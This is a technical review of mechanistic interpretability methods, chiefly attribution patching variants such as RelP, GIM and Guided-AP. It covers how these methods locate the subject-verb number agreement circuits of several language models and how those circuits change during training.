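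- **Gates.** Where the network multiplies two activations, RelP halves the gradient.

The rule for gates prevents double counting. Suppose both factors equal n, so the output is n², and the patch changes n from 3 to 0. The true effect is −9. The slope at 3 is 6, so the gradient gives −18, and half of this is −9. But if the component affects only one factor and the other stays at 3, the output is 3n, so the gradient correctly gives −9 and halving it gives −4.5.

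The researchers tested RelP on 100 sentence pairs from the indirect-object task. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models and calculated how well each method's scores correlated with the measured effects. In the table, AtP is plain attribution patching.

| Model | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
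|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
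| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP does better than plain attribution patching in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gain is largest for MLP outputs, and in GPT-2 Large the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956, but the gain is small for the MLP outputs of Gemma2-2B. For attention outputs the gain is usually small because attribution patching already does well there, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching does slightly better than RelP.

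In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62. One model isn't enough to tell whether size is the reason, but the near-perfect figures all come from models with about a billion parameters or fewer. Correlation also ignores the scale of the estimates. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the estimates are 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is perfect although every estimate is ten times too large. A high correlation is therefore good enough for shortlisting components, but not for deciding how much of the gap a component accounts for.

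### Running forwards or backwards

Contextual decomposition (CD), attribution patching and RelP all treat each nonlinear step as a sum, because only a sum divides neatly into a contribution from each input. CD works forwards from one source to everything that comes later, while the other two work backwards from one output, such as the agreement gap, to every component.

To estimate how each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects one output, CD-T needs up to 144 decompositions per example, while RelP needs one backward pass. To estimate how one head affects thousands of later neurons, CD needs one decomposition, while RelP would need a backward pass for each neuron.

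They also divide the step differently. In the earlier example, a tanh receives 1.0 from the chosen source and −0.5 from elsewhere, and outputs 0.462. The table gives the credit for each input, measured against an input of zero.

| Method | Credit for 1.0 | Credit for −0.5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CD, averaged over orders | 0.843 | −0.381 | 0.462 |
| Fixed ratio, as in RelP | 0.924 | −0.462 | 0.462 |
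| Gradient | 0.786 | −0.393 | 0.393 |
| Deleting each input alone | 0.924 | −0.299 | 0.625 |

Unlike the gradient, CD and the ratio rule both account for the whole output, but neither matches the effect of deletion for both inputs when each is deleted on its own. The ratio rule is right about the first input only because, with these two numbers, deleting it happens to change the output from tanh(0.5) to tanh(−0.5).

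If both inputs are 3.0, CD and the ratio rule give each a credit of 0.5, while the gradient gives each about 0.0001. Deleting one input changes the output by 0.005, and deleting both changes it by 1. The gradient is therefore closer to the effect of deleting one input, while CD and the ratio rule are closer to the effect of deleting both. So a method that poorly estimates the effect of intervening on a single component may still be useful for predicting the effect of intervening on a group.

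### Correcting the estimate with curvature

In the tanh example, the component itself is nonlinear. Zhang and Wang find that in real models most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. They compared the metric's curvature with respect to a neuron's input with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The metric's curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates with the activation function's curvature produced errors of more than 750%.

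They therefore add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, in which H contains the second derivatives of the metric through the whole network:

effect ≈ (n′ − n) · ∂L/∂n + ½ (n′ − n)ᵀ H (n′ − n)

A second backward pass gives this term without computing all of H. One correction is not always enough, so they also divide the patch into several steps and correct each one. Here are the results for the tanh example.

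| Estimate | From 3 to 0 | From 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | −0.995 | −0.23 |
| Gradient | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Fixed ratio | −0.995 | −0.66 |
| Average gradient, three points | −0.994 | −0.22 |
| Gradient with one correction | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Gradient with three corrected steps | −0.90 | −0.20 |

To test this on language models, Zhang and Wang looked at the five components with the largest measured effects in each case. They calculated the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the range of the true effects. The table shows some of the results.

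| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

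The corrections work well for indirect objects in GPT-2 and Llama. In Pythia-410M, a single correction overshoots and doubles the error. On factual questions, a large error remains with every method. In Gemma-2-2B, five corrected steps and integrated gradients have almost the same error, although both should converge to the true effect. Something other than curvature may cause much of the remaining error, or the path may bend too sharply for either method to be accurate in so few steps.

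Zhang and Wang also divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate, and treat a high ratio as a warning that the estimate is unreliable. In the tanh example the ratio is about 3. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components, including 89% of all components with errors above 50%. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

One head in GPT-2 had the seventh-largest measured effect on the indirect-object task, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The warning score flagged it, and one correction moved it up to 12th.

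The researchers propose correcting only the flagged components. But they count two backward passes for each corrected head, plus a forward pass, whereas patching the head takes one forward pass and has no approximation error. This makes the correction hard to justify for a short list of heads if a researcher can simply patch them.

### Correcting the estimate with a few real patches

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses real patches to correct the estimates. Its method, Guided-AP, relies on the observation that the estimates for many components err in the same direction on a given sentence. It patches a small sample of components, some with high estimates and some with low, takes the median error, and adds it to the estimate for every component it hasn't patched. It then uses its remaining patches on the components with the highest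 estimates.

Suppose the errors in a sample of five components are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The method adds the median, 0.03, to the other estimates. The mean would be 0.124, mostly because one component has an error of 0.50.

Number agreement was one of the three tasks. With 256 real patches for the neurons in each MLP layer, Guided-AP reduced the average error on agreement by 19.9% in Gemma-2-9B, 10.9% in Qwen3-14B and 13.7% in Qwen3-32B, compared with a method that takes equally long and uses all its patches on the neurons with the highest estimates.

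The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error of only the components with the highest estimates and applied it to the rest, the error on agreement in Gemma rose by 80%.

The same experiments suggest that plain attribution patching is quite accurate for agreement. The researchers measured how many of the highest-ranked neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B they had to patch before the total error fell to 1% of the total effect. They needed 32 for agreement, 2,416 for indirect objects and 5,664 for factual questions. Guided-AP was slower than this procedure on agreement because there was so little error left to correct. The experiments covered only MLP neurons in a few layers, so they don't show whether effects are as easy to estimate for attention heads.

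Zhang and colleagues tried to use each attention head's typical error on earlier sentences to correct the estimate of its average effect on new ones. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual questions but did not clearly help with agreement.

Even a perfect estimate would miss dormant backup heads, because patching one head at a time misses them too.

### Estimating the effect of several changes at once

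Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* that the effect of one change alone is the wrong target for finding circuits. They describe redundancy within a single attention head. Suppose a head at the end of "The keys near the cabinets" divides its attention equally between the two nouns, and both supply the value 1 for "plural". If the score for "keys" falls, the softmax moves the weight to "cabinets" and the output remains 1. The gradient for each score is therefore close to zero, although lowering both scores would change the output. The researchers found such cases in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 per input on average.

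GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) flattens the softmax during the backward pass. Positions with other values then receive some weight, so the gradients for the two nouns no longer cancel. GIM also uses RelP's rules for normalisation and gates, and applies the halving inside attention too.

GIM is a poor choice for predicting the effect of patching a single head. In Zhang and Wang's comparison, it was significantly worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On indirect objects in GPT-2, its error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. However, GIM is designed to estimate the joint effect of several changes, so this comparison is not a fair test of its intended use.

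### Which method finds the best circuits

The 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods by the circuits they find. Its tasks cover indirect object identification, addition, subtraction, multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard school science questions, but not number agreement. In the first results, attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best.

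*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) defines the benchmark's two measures, both computed from the faithfulness of circuits of increasing size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

A circuit can have a faithfulness above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. Suppose one method finds three circuits with faithfulness 0.5, 2.0 and 1.4. If we treat the areas as simple averages, its CPR is 1.3 and its CMD is 0.63. Another method finds circuits with 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which give a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03. The first method is better at finding components that promote the right answer, but the second reproduces the model's behavior more closely.

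Edin and colleagues report these CPR scores on the benchmark's public test set. The average covers four models, and the other columns are for the largest, Llama-3.1 8B.

| Method | Average | Indirect objects | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
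| EAP-IG, stepping through activations | 1.30 | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| EAP-IG, stepping through inputs | 1.56 | 2.08 | 0.99 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.98 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.54 | 1.09 | 1.65 | 1.39 | 1.65 |

GIM led on every task in the largest model, though only slightly on arithmetic. It also beat an ensemble of EAP-IG and a learned selection of connections in all three cases where the table has scores for both: 2.24 to 2.23 on indirect objects in GPT-2, and 2.02 to 1.88 on indirect objects and 2.47 to 1.22 on multiple choice in Qwen-2.5 0.5B. On CMD, GIM was only about as good as EAP-IG.

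The same comparison includes real patching of one connection at a time, which is computationally feasible only in the small models. Patching had the highest CPR, 2.30, on indirect objects in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B it scored 1.21, well below EAP-IG's 1.63 and GIM's 2.02. Measuring each connection's individual effect exactly therefore does not guarantee the best circuit. This makes sense if connections interact, because the benchmark removes many of them at once.

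Some tasks remain difficult on the stricter measure. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports CMD scores on Llama 3.1 for integrated gradients applied to components rather than connections. The distance was 0.19 for indirect objects and 0.18 for arithmetic, but 0.67 for both sets of science questions.

As of October 2026, which method ranked first still depended on the measure. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JunTaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components, and compares it with the recent method MAttr on twelve combinations of model and task from the benchmark. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the full model. JunTaLearner did better on CMD, with an average distance of about 0.24 compared with 0.92 for MAttr. These circuits consist of whole components, while GIM's consist of connections, so the two studies'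 scores can't be combined into a single ranking.

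## Agreement circuits found by attribution and tested by intervention

Four groups of researchers have applied the whole procedure to number agreement. They score every candidate component with an attribution method, select the highest-scoring ones, and then intervene on them. The groups differ mainly in what they count as a component, which is largely why their circuits range from 19 components to tens of thousands.

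### Circuits made of features

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, build circuits from features instead of neurons or attention heads, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The features come from sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks that Solinsky and Pakhomov also used. An autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

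Each v is a feature, a fixed direction in activation space, and the f in front of it is the feature's activation, which is never negative. The term b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training favours small errors and few active features. At "keys", the sum might contain 3.0 times a direction for plural nouns, 1.2 times a direction for words about doors, and a small error.

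The researchers trained autoencoders for Pythia-70M with 64 features per entry in the activation vector. For Gemma-2-2B, they used existing autoencoders with 8 features per entry.

They then estimate the effect of patching each feature at each position in the sentence, using integrated gradients with ten steps. They average these estimates over many sentence pairs and keep every feature whose average effect exceeds a threshold in absolute value. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects in the earliest layers.

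In the first of the four sentence types, the verb directly follows the subject ("The parents"). In the second and third, a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") or a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") comes between them. In the fourth, the verb is inside the relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). Marks and colleagues measure each circuit's faithfulness on sentence pairs not used in the search. They leave the first third of the circuit out of this test because the early components respond to particular words, and the test sentences contain different words. The results therefore give little evidence about how the model first recognises that a noun is plural.

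| Model | Features that explain most of the performance | Neurons that explain half |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 |

The feature circuits were also more complete. Ablating a few of their nodes eliminated the models' performance on the task, whereas getting the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

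The comparison favours features in one respect, because the circuits in the table may also include the errors ε, and each error is a whole vector that counts as one node. A circuit of 100 nodes can therefore contain a lot of information that no feature describes. When the researchers removed the errors from the residual stream, performance fell severely and never came close to the full model's. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

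Marks and colleagues also analyzed some circuits by hand to see how the models choose between "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". In both models, some features detect the number of the main subject and directly promote the matching verb form. Others detect where a prepositional phrase or relative clause begins and ends, and help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. Gemma also has features that follow the number of a noun phrase's main noun and stay active until the phrase ends, much like the long-distance number units in the LSTM. To keep the manual analysis manageable, the researchers chose small circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description leaves out most of what the models do on these sentences.

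The circuit for relative clauses overlapped a lot with the one for prepositional phrases, but less with the circuits for the two sentence types in which the verb directly follows its subject. Finlayson and colleagues had found the same division in GPT-2. Both results may arise simply because a model does not have to carry number information across other words when the verb comes right after its subject.

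Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated the experiment on Pythia-70M with the same autoencoders and three of the four sentence types, but ranked the components with RelP. Their feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, and RelP needed one backward pass instead of ten steps. For neuron circuits, RelP did better than integrated gradients, but recovering half of the performance still required roughly 1,500 neurons, so a better ranking alone did not make neurons competitive with features.

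### What counts as a neuron

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single entry of an activation vector, including the entries of an MLP layer's output. But an MLP layer first computes the activation of each hidden neuron with a nonlinear function, then uses a matrix to mix these activations into the output. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that researchers should look for circuits in the hidden neurons' activations, before they are mixed.

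Suppose a hidden neuron that detects plural nouns has an activation of 2 and writes the pattern (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Its signal is a single number before the mixing and becomes (1, −1, 1, 1) afterwards, so a circuit made of output entries needs all four to preserve it. In Pythia-1b, each pattern has 2,048 entries, and 8,192 neurons write to the same entries.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same four sentence types. For each type, the researchers ranked components on 300 sentence pairs, selected the highest-ranked as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output entries, but somewhat larger than circuits of features. Ranking the neurons with RelP closed the gap with features.

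The abstract's figure of about 100 neurons for a circuit that controls the behaviour is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Near-perfect faithfulness and completeness took about 200. A neuron counts once for every position where it appears, so the number of distinct neurons is smaller. In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, hidden neurons came close to features and again needed far smaller circuits than output entries.

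The 200 neurons do not fully account for agreement. The researchers ablate only other MLP neurons in this test, so the attention heads that carry number to the verb still work.

The experiment removes one argument for learned features, that a faithful circuit of neurons has to be enormous. Neurons also leave no error term and can be found without training an autoencoder. Not needing autoencoders helps when following a circuit through training, because each snapshot of the model would otherwise need its own autoencoders, or at least a check that the old ones still fit.

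Crowdworkers in the study by Marks and colleagues rated features as significantly more interpretable than neurons, but Marks and colleagues used the broader definition of a neuron.

The neuron paper examined a circuit of 500 nodes for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject and the preposition, it mostly found middle-layer neurons that encode the noun's number, and at the last noun, it found neurons in very late layers that encode the number of the upcoming verb. One neuron responds to plural nouns in several languages. Another responds to plural subjects in English, although its automatically generated description mentions the Portuguese word "podem" and "direct references to objects or concepts". The researchers recognised its role only from the text that activates it most.

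A short list of neurons does not automatically give a diagram that a person can follow, because the connections between them can be far more numerous. When the circuit was built from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, it needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

### From a ranking to a circuit of 19 parts

Yao and colleagues built a circuit small enough to describe part by part. They needed attribution only for the neurons of Pythia-1b. The model has 128 attention heads, so they measured the necessity and sufficiency of every head directly at the position before the verb. Gidi and colleagues similarly patched every head in their multilingual study.

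Their sentences have the form "The guard near the doctors", with 16 subject nouns for people, six prepositions, and the verb pairs "is/are", "was/were" and "has/have". They used 400 minimal pairs to rank the neurons and 192 other pairs to test the result. Ranking every neuron at one position took about 40 seconds on a single graphics processor. One intervention on a whole test set took one or two seconds, so testing each of the 131,000 neurons individually would have taken one and a half to three days for each position and measure.

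Yao and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation by its RelP coefficient. This estimates the neuron's contribution relative to an activation of zero, although their interventions use averages and patches. The mismatch was harmless, since scoring the change between the two sentences of a pair gave the same top 50 neurons in the same order, probably because many of the important neurons are already close to zero for either singular or plural. Integrated gradients agreed with RelP on 44 of the top 50.

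They added a few hand-picked neurons to those with high RelP scores. To pick them, they looked for neurons that write along the direction that represents number in each layer, which they had found earlier with distributed alignment search. This gave 21 candidates. They then removed one neuron at a time, always the one whose removal changed the circuit's scores least, and stopped after three.

The final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head, head 7 of layer 13. (Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so layer 15 is the last.) Ten of the neurons are at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, and the other eight are at the position before the verb, in layers 14 and 15. The subject neurons strengthen the number signal, the head carries it to the position before the verb, and the eight neurons there turn it into a preference for a verb form.

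### Testing the circuit

For comparison, Yao and colleagues also intervened on the whole region they searched, which they call the scope. It consists of the same head, all neurons in layers 1 to 12 at the subject, and all neurons in layers 14 and 15 before the verb, about 115,000 neurons in total. The table also includes interventions on the head alone and on two parts of it. A positive gap favours the correct verb form.

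| What the researchers changed | Gap after ablation | Necessity | Gap after patching | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.48 | – | 3.48 | – |
| Head and 18 neurons | 0.76 | 78% | −2.29 | 83% |
| Whole scope | 0.58 | 83% | −2.64 | 88% |
| Head alone | 1.15 | 67% | −1.25 | 68% |
| One direction in the head | 1.01 | 71% | −1.50 | 71% |
| The rest of the head | 3.64 | −5% | 3.71 | −3% |

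Ablating the circuit lowers the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a fall of 78%. The correct form is typically 32 times as probable as the other one before ablation and about twice as probable after it. Patching every component from the other half of the pair lowers the gap by 5.77, from 3.48 to −2.29, which makes the verb form for the opposite number about ten times as probable as the original one. Changing the subject itself lowers the gap by 6.96, to −3.48, so the patch achieves 83% of a full switch.

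The circuit contains roughly one in every 6,000 neurons in the scope and has about 94% of the whole scope's effect on both measures. This is strong evidence that the other neurons in the scope add little to the circuit's effect.

In another test the researchers replaced the activations of all neurons in the scope except those in the circuit with values from randomly chosen sentences. The gap was 3.68 when the subjects of those sentences matched the original subject in number and 3.54 when they didn't, so the neurons outside the circuit carried almost no number information that affected the verb. But if the head's output stayed fixed in this test, a small effect at the subject is partly guaranteed, because the subject affects the verb mainly through that head.

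Most of the circuit's effect comes from the head. Changing only the head gives 67% necessity and 68% sufficiency, and the 18 neurons add 11 and 15 points. The subject neurons still matter, because part of their effect reaches the verb through the head and is already included in the head's score, but they are less decisive than the totals suggest. Without the head, it takes about 31 subject neurons, chosen by RelP ranking, to reach 50% on both measures, so the ten in the circuit probably would not reach 50% on their own.

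Nearly all the head's information about number lies along one direction. Yao and colleagues found this direction with distributed alignment search, and three training runs gave almost identical scores. Intervening on the other 255 dimensions slightly increases the gap, so the rest of the head works weakly against agreement. The effects of the direction and of the rest add up almost exactly to the effect of the whole head, so they show no sign of interacting.

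### What the neurons respond to

The researchers recorded the ten subject neurons on the singular and plural forms of 447 nouns and on 144 non-nouns. All ten respond to plurals. One in layer 5 averages 3.31 on plural nouns, −0.10 on singular nouns and −0.11 on non-nouns. So at the subject, these neurons mark the plural and respond to singular nouns much as they do to words without number. This fits the asymmetry that Solinsky and Pakhomov found with autoencoder features.

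Before the verb, some neurons respond to plural subjects and others to singular ones. The strongest plural neuron has an average activation of 2.88 after plural subjects and −0.06 after singular ones, and it promotes "are", "were" and "have". The strongest singular neuron averages 1.67 after singular subjects and −0.05 after plural ones, and it promotes "is", "was" and "has". Singular could still be the default, because the singular neuron might be active whenever no plural signal switches it off.

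Only three of the eight neurons before the verb support agreement. The other five respond to the subject's number but push towards the wrong verb form. Ablating all five raises the gap by 24.7%, to about 4.3. Yao and colleagues kept them because they wanted to describe the mechanism rather than maximise a score, but they don't explain why the model has them.

### Other sentences, and one that defeats the circuit

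The researchers chose the circuit using one sentence type and then tested it on others. For natural text, they took 80 sentence beginnings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and wrote a counterpart for each by hand.

| Sentence type | Example | Gap | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The guard near the doctors | 3.48 | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause | The guard that liked the doctor | 4.48 | 86% | 89% |
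| Object relative clause | The guard that the doctor liked | 4.30 | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | The guard | 6.49 | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | The symptoms of AML | 4.29 | 73% | 82% |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | 3.70 | not reported | 42% |

The circuit's sufficiency was 82% with new subject nouns and 85% with 36 new verb pairs, so it does not depend on the specific words the researchers used to find it. It also scored between 81% and 88% when they added adjectives, lengthened the phrase after the subject or put words before the subject.

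One of these variations rules out the shortcut of copying the first noun's number. In "At the office, the guard near the doctors", the first noun is "office", but the model still preferred the correct form, with a gap of 4.33. The circuit's sufficiency was 85%.

In the relative-clause sentences, the noun inside the clause was always singular, so the evidence doesn't cover singular subjects with plural attractors, which were the harder case for the LSTM. It also doesn't show whether the circuit explains the mistakes transformers make in such clauses.

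The circuit works less well when an adverb is added after the last noun. Patching it lowers the gap from 3.70 to 0.56, so the model still prefers the original verb form. A full switch would have lowered the gap to −3.87. The adverb doesn't make agreement harder for the model, since the gap before patching is slightly larger than without the adverb. Some of the information about the subject's number must therefore reach the verb by routes outside the circuit.

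Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons before the verb may work only after a noun phrase, and that other neurons take over after an adverb. This may be part of the explanation, but I doubt it is all of it. When the researchers patch the head, all the neurons outside the circuit can still respond to the new value, including any that take over. If the head still carried as much information about number as it does in the original sentences, I would expect sufficiency to be closer to its usual 68%. The score of 42% suggests that the head itself matters less after an adverb. Measuring the head alone on these sentences would test this.

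Activations can also fail to transfer between sentence types. Patching from a prepositional-phrase sentence into "The guard" gives a sufficiency of 85%, but patching in the other direction gives only 59%. In "The guard", the subject is also the last word before the verb, so the head and the neurons upstream and downstream of it all act at a single position. Their activations may not work as inputs to the later parts of the model in a longer sentence.

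### How much of agreement the circuit explains

Yao and colleagues describe their circuit as a sparse representation of one route, and list the choices they made to find it. They don't claim that it is the complete mechanism.

Picking the neurons by hand is the least worrying of these choices. All 18 neurons in the circuit rank in the top 35 by both RelP and integrated gradients, so attribution alone would have put them on a short list. Narrowing that list to these 18 still took judgement, and the researchers do not rule out a smaller or better set. They also say that turning their approach into a general procedure for other tasks would take more work.

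The choice of scope matters more. It leaves out the first MLP layer and every position except the subject and the word before the verb. The two omitted positions with "the" hardly matter, but the preposition's strongest neuron has a RelP score of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the strongest neuron at the subject. At the end of training, patching only what the layer-13 head reads from the preposition has about half the effect of patching only what it reads from the subject. Evidently, some information about the subject's number reaches the verb through the preposition.

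A second head, in layer 15, also carries number. The lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores is 14%. Routes outside the circuit, such as this one, help to explain why the model still leans towards the right verb after the ablation, with a gap of 0.76. Comparing the circuit with the scope cannot reveal these routes, because both leave them out.

The circuit also begins with the subject already identified, since Yao and colleagues know which word it is and intervene there. The 18 neurons amplify the subject's number or turn that number into a verb form, and none has the role of making the head read from "guard" instead of "doctors". Yet agreement is difficult when there is an attractor because the model has to choose the right noun. The researchers do not report whether the circuit behaves differently on the attractor sentences that the model gets wrong.

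The results indicate that in Pythia-1b, a subject's number influences the verb mostly through one direction in one head, at least when the verb doesn't follow an adverb, and that a small number of neurons do much of the processing before and after that head. How the model finds the subject is still unknown.

### How the circuit changes during training

Pythia-1b was already highly accurate by training step 2,000 of 143,000, but most of the final circuit was not yet in place. For several snapshots of the model, Yao and colleagues estimated how many of the top-ranked subject neurons were needed for both necessity and sufficiency to reach at least 50%. They tested sets of 1, 2, 4, 8 neurons and so on, and interpolated between them. They also measured every head again. The table gives the lower of each head's two scores.

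| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | 30.7% | below 3.5% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 15.1% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% |

The number of neurons falls steeply at first and then varies between about 20 and 40. The larger sets contain most of the neurons in the smaller ones. All 21 neurons at step 18,000 were among the 42 at step 8,000, and 20 of them were among the 41 at step 50,000. The set had already shrunk from 555 to 42 while a layer-15 head still ranked first, so the change of head can't be the only cause.

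The counts call for some caution because they depend on the attribution method. If RelP ranks neurons less accurately early in training, more neurons will be needed to reach 50%, even if a smaller set would be enough. Yao and colleagues partly checked this with a version of the score that also includes effects passing through later MLP layers. They measured the share of a 1,024-neuron pool's contribution to the heads that comes from the 16 highest-ranked neurons. For necessity, this share rose from 12% at step 2,000 to 52% at the end of training with the original score, and from 11% to 55% with the other version. Both versions use RelP, so an error common to both would remain.

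Path patching showed that early in training, the important neurons mostly sent their signal to head 7 of layer 15 or read from it. As the layer-13 head took over, they began to work through both heads, and by the end they worked mainly through the layer-13 head. The earlier layer leaves more room for processing, because the head's output can pass through the neurons of layers 14 and 15, while the output of a head in the last layer goes almost straight to the model's output.

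The researchers also followed ten training runs of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. In all ten, fewer subject neurons were needed at the end than at step 2,000, although in some runs the number rose for part of that time. In the eight runs without known training problems, it fell from between 345 and 766 neurons to between 6 and 58. The set of three leading heads changed between the two points in every run. The most important head changed in six runs but moved to an earlier layer in only three, so the move from layer 15 to layer 13 in Pythia-1b is not a general pattern.

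Yao and colleagues suggest that the model first builds a circuit from whatever features are useful, and that this circuit then serves as a scaffold for a smaller, more specialised one. They have not tested this explanation.

The two problem runs had sudden spikes in their training loss. In one, agreement did not get worse, but the neurons responsible for it changed completely. The model needed 12 subject neurons at step 50,000 and 30 at the end, none of them among the original 12. In the other run, the model lost much of its ability to agree and had to relearn it. Its set of neurons grew from 35 at step 50,000 to 255 at the end of training, and only one of the original 35 was still in it.

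## Using located components to change behaviour

Yao and colleagues patched one head and 18 neurons in Pythia-1b, and the model then preferred the wrong verb. They were looking for evidence about how the model works, and a test of that kind has to show that the model normally uses the patched components. When the goal is to change what a model writes, the edit has to work on new inputs and leave other behaviour alone.

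Locating where a model stores number and changing which verb it produces are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Suppose a researcher adds 10 to the decoder bias of "are", the constant that is part of its logit in every context. The model now prefers "are" in nearly every context, including after "The key to the cabinet". The edit reliably produces plural verbs, but the decoder bias is the same after every subject, so it can't be where the model stores number. Conversely, a head may carry number in every normal run, but removing it may change nothing because a backup takes over.

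### One number direction for English and Spanish

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, located the components for agreement in Gemma 2B and used them to change verbs in another language. They patched activations between English pairs such as "The executive that embarrassed the manager" and "The executives that embarrassed the manager". Head 7 of layer 13 had the largest effect of the attention heads at the last position. It has the same number as the main head in Pythia-1b by coincidence.

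The head's output varies mainly along one direction, which separates singular from plural subjects. A few MLP neurons in the same and later layers read this direction. The strongest has a negative activation after singular subjects, which promotes "is", "has" and "was", and a positive activation after plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were". One neuron can promote both singular and plural verbs because Gemma's MLP layers multiply two values computed from the residual stream, so an activation can be large and either positive or negative. In Pythia-1b, separate neurons promoted the singular and plural forms.

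The model uses the same head for Spanish sentences such as "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" ("The engineer who helped the singer"), but the last MLP layer contributes more in Spanish than in English. One neuron in that layer responds only to plural subjects and promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English.

To test whether the direction is shared, the researchers found it in English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones:

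a′ = a ± αv

Here a is the head's output at the last position, v is the English direction with length 1, and α sets the size of the change. On average, adding v on sentences with a singular subject made the model favour the plural verb, and subtracting it on sentences with a plural subject made the model favour the singular verb.

The paper reports average logit differences, not the share of sentences in which the verb flipped. The average can change sign even when some verbs don't flip. For example, if the singular form's advantage after steering is −3, −3, −2 and 1 in four sentences, the plural is favoured on average, but the singular is still favoured in the fourth sentence.

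The size of the change also matters. In the shorter version of the paper, Ferrando and Costa-jussà found v from only 50 English examples and made the added vector as long as the head's whole output. Adding such a large vector may move the output outside its normal range. In the longer version, they chose α on separate validation data. Setting the output's component along v to its value after a real plural subject would be a closer test of what the model normally does, but neither version does this.

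The evidence on side effects is encouraging but limited. Tokens other than verbs mostly kept their places among the top predictions. In the published example, the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" left the top ten, and the plural forms "son" and "eran" entered it. The highest-ranked verb also dropped from fourth place to seventh and changed from "was" to "are", so the edit affected more than number.

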